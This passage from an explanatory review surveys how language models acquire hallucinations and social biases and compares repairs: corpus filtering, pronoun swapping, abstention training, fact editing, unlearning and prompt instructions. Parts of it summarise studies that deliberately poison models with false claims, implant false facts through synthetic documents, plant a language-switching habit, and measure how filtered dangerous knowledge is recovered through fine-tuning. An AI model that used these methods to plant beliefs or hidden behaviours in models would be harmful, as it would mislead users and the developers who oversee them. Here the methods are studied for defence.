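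OpenAI's 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra therefore can't be compared with Gemini 4's 4% or Fable 5.2's 57%. The figures come from different questions and may also count different things. The Next Web doesn't explain whether OpenAI's rate is a share of questions, of answers or of individual claims. A comparison would need the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each model on the same questions.

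Models have clearly improved on AA-Omniscience since its launch in November 2025, when the best net score was only slightly above zero and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, removing those that had become too easy, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. But that change lowered most models' scores, which makes Fable's 67 more impressive.

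Memorized test questions probably don't explain the improvement. The company publishes some questions and keeps the others private, and across 86 models the average difference in net score between the two sets was only 0.2 points, so it's unlikely that many models had trained on the published answers.

### Stereotypes in invented people

A single average rate of bias can also hide changes in individual biases. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to invent diverse user profiles and collected 10,000 from each. Every profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, along with a social class, education, occupation and main interest. The researchers measured how strongly each of the first four was linked to each of the last four, such as gender to occupation.

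They used Cramér's V, a standard measure of association:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(k-1,\,r-1)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of profiles, *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories, such as three genders and five occupations, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two characteristics were unrelated. *V* ranges from 0, when gender and occupation are unrelated, to 1, when the association is as strong as possible. The researchers rescaled the results so that a score above 1 means a very strong association for a table of that size.

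| Model | Average of 16 pairings | Ethnicity and occupation | Sexual orientation and occupation | Gender and social class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 0.40 |

The average fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting point, but the link between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5.

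The ranking of the 16 associations by strength changed much less than their average strength. Across the pairings, GPT-5's scores correlate at 0.92 with those of both GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium, a model from a French company. GPT-5 is therefore no more similar to the earlier OpenAI model than to an unrelated one, so the correlation between the two OpenAI models is not good evidence of inheritance. The common pattern may come from similar web text, or partly from the measure itself, since names may be linked more strongly to everything else in any set of profiles.

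A high Cramér's V score doesn't necessarily indicate a traditional stereotype. In profiles generated by OpenAI's models before GPT-5, about 8% of bisexual people and 10% of heterosexual people worked in IT and software. In the GPT-5 models' profiles, the figures were 26% and 17%. The difference reversed direction, but both results count as bias because Cramér's V measures only the strength of an association. Its baseline is no association between the characteristics, rather than labour statistics.

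### Explicit and implicit bias

A stereotype can also disappear from a model's explicit answers but still affect its decisions. Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested four generations of OpenAI models for explicit and implicit bias in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*. To measure explicit bias, they described someone's decision, such as evacuating before a possible flood, and asked the model which gender, ethnicity or political group the person most likely belonged to, allowing "unknown" as an answer. To measure implicit bias, they had the model invent 100 people from each group and decide, as each person, whether to evacuate.

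The researchers combined four scenarios with three kinds of group, which gave 12 cases. For each case, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. If 90% of the women and 60% of the men evacuated, for example, the gap would be 0.30.

| Model | Explicit bias: significant cases | Explicit bias: average gap | Implicit bias: significant cases | Implicit bias: average gap |
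|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.81 | 2 of 12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 of 12 | 0.74 | 10 of 12 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 of 12 | 0.00 | 9 of 12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 0.08 | 11 of 12 | 0.55 |

Explicit bias almost disappeared. The paper describes implicit bias as increasing, but nearly all of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and implicit bias stayed about the same after that. GPT-3's low score probably reflects a limited ability to play different people, since most of its characters made the same choice whatever their background.

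The differences in GPT-4o were often extreme. When the authorities advised people not to join a protest, 99 of 100 Asian characters obeyed, while none of the Black or Native American characters did. Each character was defined by only one demographic trait, which may have exaggerated the differences. Some of the differences match real ones in direction, though perhaps not in size. For example, real women also evacuate more often than men.

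Explicit bias may have fallen mainly because the newer models learned to choose "unknown", and the researchers excluded those answers when calculating the gap. If so, the newer models resemble a model that stops inventing birthdays by abstaining. Both do better on tests of direct answers, although what they learned from their corpora may be unchanged. This explanation also fits Tam's finding that post-training suppressed partisan writing without removing what the base model had learned.

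Newer models may also pick up associations that older ones were too limited to learn. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of Dutch street slang that combines words from several languages. The language models tested associated it with people from migrant backgrounds, as Dutch speakers do. The association was stronger in larger and newer models, possibly because they have learned the slang better.

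### The state media tests on newer models

Waight and colleagues originally tested commercial chatbots using models from 2024 or earlier, and found more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The project has since repeated the comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to its *Model Audit*, all nine still give more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

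The rerun differs from the original in two important ways:

- **Judges.** In the original tests, GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models'. In the rerun, a panel of six models judges every answer. Four of the six are also among the nine models being tested.
- **Refusals.** The original method sent refusals to the judge, and they usually lost to an actual answer. The rerun leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. This removes 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

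The original method would make a model's Chinese answers look less favourable than the new one does if the model mostly refuses questions in Chinese, and would have the opposite effect if it mostly refuses in English. The direction of the language gap has clearly persisted, but because of these changes, a difference of a few points between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.7 is not reliable evidence of a change in the models.

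Another limitation is that a small gap between languages can mean that a model leans the same way in both, rather than that it is neutral. On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time. But its English answers already describe China's political system in the government's own terms, and in a direct comparison of the models' answers, it was the most favourable to China in both languages.

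The project also repeated its comparison of 37 other countries. The *Cross-National Audit* again finds that where the press is less free, answers in the country's own language are more favourable relative to answers in English. The judging method varied even among the new models, since the six-model panel judged most of them but a single model judged DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of these questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so their results are based on rather different sets of questions.

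### Why a version series can't identify the cause

When a closed model's hallucination rate or bias changes, outsiders usually can't tell why, because the developer has changed several things at once. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. If the same is true of hallucination, the fall from 12.2% to 4.2% could come from more reliable text, a larger model that stores more facts, or a reward that no longer favours guessing. Any of the three could produce the same rate, though each would leave different errors in the next version.

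Even the direction of the trend can depend on which model represents a generation. In Cao and colleagues' bias test, GPT-5 had a much higher average score than GPT-4, but the small GPT-5 nano had exactly the same score as GPT-4. Model size had no consistent effect either. The largest model was the least biased in the GPT-4.1 series but the most biased in the GPT-5 series.

The developer can sometimes find the cause in its own records, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to a reward for playful language. Outsiders have a better chance of finding it with an open series in which only one training stage changes. For example, Olmo 3.1 Think differs from Olmo 3 Think only in its additional reinforcement learning, so the pretraining corpus and model size cannot explain its slightly lower score for factual recall.

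## What filtering, correction and retraining can remove

A developer can try to remove an error by retraining the model on changed text, adjusting the weights of a finished model, or adding an instruction to the prompt. Retraining takes the most computation because it repeats at least part of pretraining, but its effects tend to last longest. Much of the evidence comes from research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. Those experiments remove whole subjects, so they are only a rough guide to removing a single error, such as a wrong birthday.

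### Swapping pronouns

In *Pythia* (2023), researchers took four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and repeated the last 7% of their pretraining from saved checkpoints, changing masculine pronouns in the data to feminine ones. All four became less stereotyped on WinoBias, a test of whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The largest came to prefer the anti-stereotypical answer. The models lost very little general language ability.

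The swap was crude because it turned true sentences about named men into false ones. It also removed every "he" from the last part of the training data, which is a much stronger change than anyone would want in a real corpus.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change. They swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations for which OLMo 2 showed a bias, towards "she" for mostly male occupations and towards "he" for mostly female ones. They then repeated a short stretch of early pretraining on the altered text, running each version three times because even identical runs gave slightly different results. Bias fell in both directions, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

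Unlike the word counts in Dolma, these experiments provide evidence that the pronouns near an occupation cause some of the bias. But all of the models were base models. Post-training more than doubled the odds of a female character in Olmo 3's stories, so a balanced base model could still become an unbalanced assistant.

### Removing the text behind a fact

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to stop OLMo 2 from learning facts such as the capital of France. They chose facts the model had just learned and returned to the previous checkpoint. They then replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris, and trained again. The replacements made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models learned fewer of the facts, but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

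The models stopped learning a fact completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either of its terms, such as France or Paris. Doing this for many facts at once changed 17% to 44% of the documents, so removing a single obscure fact should require changing far fewer. The researchers also did not change the text the models had read before the checkpoint, which probably explains some of the knowledge that survived.

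It can't explain everything, though, because most of the facts also survived in the Wikipedia experiment, where Sindlinger and colleagues trained the second model from scratch.

### Filtering out a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a word list. In one version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of pretraining and restored nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance when completing answers about the subject without seeing a list of options, and showed no noticeable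 loss in other abilities.

A filter can also work on single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, hiding the medical tokens in each document and keeping the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, the model lost less ability in biology than when whole documents were deleted. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document deletion, the fraction was about 1/30.

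In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and used the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which lowered the probability the model gave that text. They compared this with filtering alone and with RMU, an unlearning method that trains an already pretrained model so that medical text produces meaningless internal activity while other text is processed as before. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion weights. Loss is higher when a model gives the correct answers less probability, and the last column shows how much medical text it took to make a model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

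| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Further training undoes RMU almost as quickly as it undoes filtering alone, even though RMU looks like the most thorough removal beforehand. RMU also does the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times the resistance at 113 million weights to 20 times here.

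A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which suggests that document filtering is very fragile. However, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed subject, probably because the two studies measured recovery differently. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles from very little text, and that alone makes it better at predicting them. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested their models with questions that required specific facts.

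For ordinary errors, the more relevant test is further training that isn't meant to restore the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject didn't improve, but an unfiltered model quickly recovered the same knowledge, which they had suppressed after training.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A chatbot trained without a false claim could therefore still repeat the claim after reading it in a search result.

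### What filters get wrong

A keyword filter that removes an error can also remove corrections of it, because a page that corrects an error usually has to quote it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete their own article explaining that the phrase is nonsense. If a few uncorrected copies get through, perhaps because a scan has split the phrase across two lines, the next model could learn the error with nothing in its corpus to contradict it. Correcting the phrase in the papers and leaving the explanations alone would be safer, but a person or program would have to judge each page.

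A keyword search can also miss a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After the training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

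The researchers then rewrote the posts to test the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct figure of 24 but the words "arrests for arson" still produced the arrest story in 58% of answers, while passages that said 183 people had been *charged* never produced it. So a filter that searched for the wrong number would have missed the more misleading part of the claim, the word "arrests".

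Filters for offensive text can change how groups are represented. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. They conclude that women are the most affected, but their two quality filters, which removed far more text, mostly removed a larger share of mentions of men. One cut 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. The overall effect on a corpus depends on which filters a developer combines.

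*PretrainRL* (2026) warns more generally that changing the proportions of a corpus can introduce new biases, and proposes reinforcement learning during pretraining instead. Filtering may also make models less capable. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), large models trained for long enough do best with no filter at all, and even benefit from text that looks poor. This is an argument against broad quality filters, but not much of one against removing a known falsehood, since a model can become more capable overall and still learn the wrong birthday for someone.

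Filtering training data seems to remove facts better than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies that don't depend on specific knowledge. Most social bias seems to be a tendency of this kind. The pronoun experiments changed bias by altering a pattern across many documents, and it is hard to see which documents a filter should have deleted instead.

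### Continuing to train on better text

Training an existing model further on text that omits an error, instead of pretraining a new model, doesn't always remove the error. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then trained them for 2,048 more updates on text that didn't mention the affected countries. The false answers became slightly more common, rising from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. However, Souly and colleagues studied a planted habit of switching to German that did fade under clean training.

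Training on the true capitals worked much better on direct questions, where the models then preferred the correct capital at least 96% of the time. But the researchers also had the models play a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. In one experiment, the program picked the right card 10.8% of the time with the corrected models, slightly worse than chance. It picked the right card 88.4% of the time with models that had the same corrective training but had never learned the false capitals.

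The corrected models had not retained Berlin as the capital. In the game, they chose it on only 25 of 825 boards. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become close to random, so the two rounds of training seem to have damaged their ability to use the fact. Most of this ability survived when the original training had put the false statements alongside true ones instead of replacing them. That is closer to a real corpus, where a false claim usually appears with some competing claims. Still, a developer who checks a correction only by asking the original question could miss this kind of damage.

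### Training a model to abstain

Filtering the training data can't remove a birthday the model invented, because it appears in no document. Repeating some training examples, as Miao and Kearns did, reduces such errors in some models, but teaching the model to say that it doesn't know is a more direct fix.

A developer can ask the model many questions with known answers, see which ones it tends to get wrong, and fine-tune it to abstain on those. Another option is to penalize wrong answers in reinforcement learning, so that guessing no longer earns more reward than abstaining. Either way, the developer needs an answer key but doesn't need to know where any error came from. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) applies abstention training to chatbots that answer product questions. It adds synthetic "I don't know" answers to the training data to prepare the model for questions that have no answer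 and for searches that fail.

Abstaining also withholds correct answers. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and abstains on all of them, it avoids about 30 false statements but withholds about 70 true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, and it probably makes more sense for drug doses than for trivia questions.

Abstention training works best on errors the model makes when it is unsure. If a falsehood is repeated on hundreds of pages, the model may state it as confidently as a true statement. The developer could add a question about the falsehood to the training set, but would have to know about the error first.

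A developer also can't reuse the old examples for a successor. A new base model knows different facts, so examples based on what the old model didn't know would teach the new one to decline some questions it could answer, and perhaps to answer some it couldn't. The developer can reuse the method but has to measure again what the model knows. Later training can also work against this method, especially under a scoring rule that favours guessing, like the one for mathematics in Olmo 3.

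### Editing single facts

Editing methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a fact as a link from a subject to an object, for example from a scientist to a date. They locate layers that seem to store the link, then calculate a small change to those layers' weights so that the model gives a different date for the same scientist. The developer has to know the wrong answer and the right one, but not where the error came from.

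After an edit, a model often fails to use the new fact in related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, one at a time. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model mostly failed to apply the new temperature. The test was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because each fact came with several paragraphs of background. AlphaEdit changes one simple link at a time, so the researchers had to break that background into separate edits.

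Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, implanted it much more deeply. The model used the fact in related tasks and usually defended it in an argument, unless the fact contradicted basic science. Correcting an error should be easier than implanting one, since the truth fits with everything else the model has learned, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test that. Correction may be difficult on a large scale. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote a whole collection of biology papers to contain false information, and training on the rewritten papers failed to suppress the real knowledge.

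Edits also tend to disappear when someone trains the model further. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues compared 254 combinations of models, editing methods and later training. In one case, they used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to a Llama 2 model, and 93% worked. After they fine-tuned the model on unrelated commonsense questions, 50% still worked if they had used LoRA and 24% if they had fine-tuned all the weights. Far more edits survived in other combinations. In GPT-J, an older open model, 99% of 1,000 MEMIT edits worked both before and after full fine-tuning.

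*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts learned in pretraining stayed fairly stable through the same later training that erased edits. The errors that edits correct usually come from pretraining too, so they may reappear when the edits fade.

Models can also deteriorate as edits accumulate. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) cites earlier findings of this with MEMIT, while AlphaEdit has handled up to 3,000 edits. That many would be enough to correct known mistakes about prominent people, but far too few for the long tail of rare facts.

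### Unlearning and added instructions

Unlearning methods like RMU suppress a subject without replacing it, so a model made to unlearn a wrong birthday might well guess another date. Developers don't need to trace the original source, but they need examples of the text to suppress and the text to protect. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which redirects the internal activity that unwanted text produces, had one advantage over filtering. Models treated with it resisted using a dangerous passage even when it was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no model tested withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

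An instruction in the prompt is the easiest correction to make, and it doesn't change the weights. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a system prompt asserting a false fact affected related tasks about as much as the synthetic documents did. But when the researchers told the model to reconsider, or had another model argue with it, it often went back to what it had learned in training. A persistent user could presumably undo a correction made this way too. An instruction also works only while it remains in the prompt, and Codex users can delete the one that OpenAI added against goblins. Mo and colleagues' source tags allow a more targeted instruction, to refuse questions related to a chosen dataset, but only if the developer labelled the sources before training.

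### Repairs and the next model

| Repair | What the developer has to find | After further training | For a new base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or altering the corpus | The text responsible | Survives unrelated fine-tuning | Run the filter on the new corpus |
| Abstention training | Questions the model gets wrong | Could weaken if scoring rewards guesses | Measure again, then retrain |
| Fact editing | The wrong answer and the right one | Often lost | Edit again |
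| Unlearning | Examples of the unwanted text | Quickly undone | Repeat |
| Added instruction | The unwanted behavior | Stays while it is in the prompt | Copy it |

Only changes to the training corpus require knowing where an error came from, and only they can remove it before a model learns it. A developer who can't find the source of a false birthday can still edit the answer or train the model to abstain, but must repeat this for each new base model that learns the false date from the same text.

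Developers need to rerun even a good filter on each new crawl, because new crawls contain new copies of old pages. The old model can also reintroduce an error. If a developer fixes a fault with an instruction, then uses the old model without that instruction to generate training data for its successor, the data may contain the fault, and a filter that checks only web pages won't catch it.
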